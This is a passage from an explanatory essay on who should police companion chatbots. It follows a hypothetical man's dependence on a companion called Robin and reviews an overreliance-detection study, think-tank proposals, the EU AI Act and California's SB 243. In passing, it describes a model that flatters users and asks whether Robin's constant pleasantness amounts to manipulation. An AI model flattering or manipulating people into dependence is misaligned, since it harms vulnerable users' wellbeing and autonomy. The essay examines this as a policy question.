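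Nguyen and colleagues found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2 per cent of the conversations (about 72), but observable harm in only 10.5 per cent (about 12). Even if every harmful conversation was among the 72, a provider that treated each sign of overreliance as a violation would be wrong about five times in six. They therefore recommend graduated responses, which begin when several signs recur and reinforce one another. For the man, that might mean Robin first asking after his sister and later suggesting a shorter evening, well before anyone considered locking him out.

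The technical part looks feasible. Open-source models detected twelve of the fourteen behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration, and the researchers ran them on their own machines, so no chats went to an outside company. Robin's maker could do the same and keep its customers' most private conversations in-house.

The study provides weaker evidence about what happens over months, because only 63 participants supplied usable timestamps, and half of their chat histories spanned about two and a half hours or less. A deployer with a year of chats on its servers could learn much more about how dependence develops. But it might not want to, because if it found that a tenth of its best customers were in trouble, it would have to act.

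### The case for making providers do more

The Center for American Progress argued in 2024 that providers were leaving too much to deployers. In ChatGPT and similar products, providers ran abuse filters that users couldn't switch off. Deployers who used the same models through an API usually only had to agree to the usage policy, and outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone enforced it. Providers also required deployers of human-like chatbots to disclose that users were talking to an AI, but had no clear way to check that they did. The report's conclusion that "Ultimately, right now, no one is responsible" is an exaggeration, because the contract made the deployer responsible, although no one regularly checked whether deployers complied.

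The paper's best argument is that a user who noticed something wrong in a deployer's app had almost no easy way to tell the company behind the model, and might not even know which company that was. The user could tell the deployer, but a deployer that is breaking the rules has no incentive to pass the complaint on.

The think tank wanted every app to include a way to report violations to both companies, and wanted a human to review appeals promptly. It also proposed that content moderation be on by default. A deployer would have to justify switching it off to the provider, which would then keep access to the inputs and outputs for a fixed period. The think tank also called for providers to employ enough staff to enforce the rules they had already published.

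These proposals would help the garden shop's customers more than the man. Moderation might catch a message about suicide, but it would find nothing to flag in his ordinary conversations with Robin. He is also unlikely to report a companion he is fond of. His sister might, but the proposal gives the right to report only to people "using an LLM", and she has never opened the app. For companion AI, that right should extend to relatives and friends, even though some of them will complain about relationships they merely dislike.

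In 2024, some providers kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days, which is too short to reveal a problem that takes six months to develop. But if OpenAI stored a year of the man's conversations with Robin, it would hold a very intimate record of someone who may not know that OpenAI is involved.

Providers can argue that deployers know their users and the context better, and much of that argument is right. Three hours of use a night may be alarming in a companion app but normal in a language course, so OpenAI would struggle to write one limit for both. Reading everyone's chats to tell the difference would be worse than the problem.

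In a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Ian Brown sensibly proposed giving each duty to whoever in the supply chain can best carry it out. On that principle, OpenAI should deal with a model that flatters people, because no deployer can retrain it, and Robin's maker should watch for dependence and set limits on use.

Robin's maker is best able to notice the man's dependence, but it may also have the strongest reason to overlook it. Deployers' superior knowledge is a good reason to give them the first duty to act, but it doesn't justify leaving them unchecked. OpenAI could ask companion apps to explain how they look for dependence and what they do when they find it, and then audit a few of them. That would take more staff than publishing a policy, but far fewer than monitoring every user.

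### Duties in law

Like the garden shop's customers, the man isn't a party to the deployer's contract with OpenAI. If Robin's maker ignores the rules, OpenAI can choose whether to penalise it. Legislators can impose the duty on someone directly and let people other than OpenAI enforce it.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with its duties starting in stages, uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from how they are used in OpenAI's context. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. OpenAI is therefore the provider of the model, and Robin's maker is the provider of the Robin system. A care home that offered Robin to its residents would be a deployer, but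 the man is neither a provider nor a deployer because he uses Robin at home for personal purposes.

The difference matters because the Act gives providers and deployers different duties. Providers of systems that talk to people, in this case Robin's maker, must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A start-up that calls itself a deployer, the term the Center for American Progress would use, could look up the wrong duties. The Act's heavier duties for deployers, such as monitoring, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems, and being a companion doesn't by itself make a chatbot high-risk.

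The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) objects that the prohibited practices focus on workplaces and schools and ignore the intimate settings where these relationships form. That is true of the Act's ban on inferring emotions, but the Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm in any setting. To apply that ban, someone would have to show that Robin manipulated the man, and being pleasant every evening would be weak evidence of manipulation.

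California regulates companion chatbots more directly. Its law SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025 and in effect since the start of 2026, applies to operators, meaning those who make a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. Operators must have a protocl for preventing suicide, make clear that the chatbot is an AI and regularly remind minors of this. People injured by a violation can sue, a right that no usage policy gives them. The law exempts bots that only do customer service, such as the garden shop's. New York also passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, according to UT Austin, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into them.

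SB 243 would help the man in a crisis but do little in the six months before it, because he already knows that Robin is an AI and is too old to receive the law's reminders. The law also places its duties on Robin's maker, which offers the companion to the public, and apparently not on OpenAI, which only supplies the model. That fits Brown's principle for most of what the law requires. But the Center for American Progress had warned Congress against holding only the model provider or only the deployer accountable, and under SB 243 OpenAI has no duty to find out whether Robin's maker has a suicide protocol.
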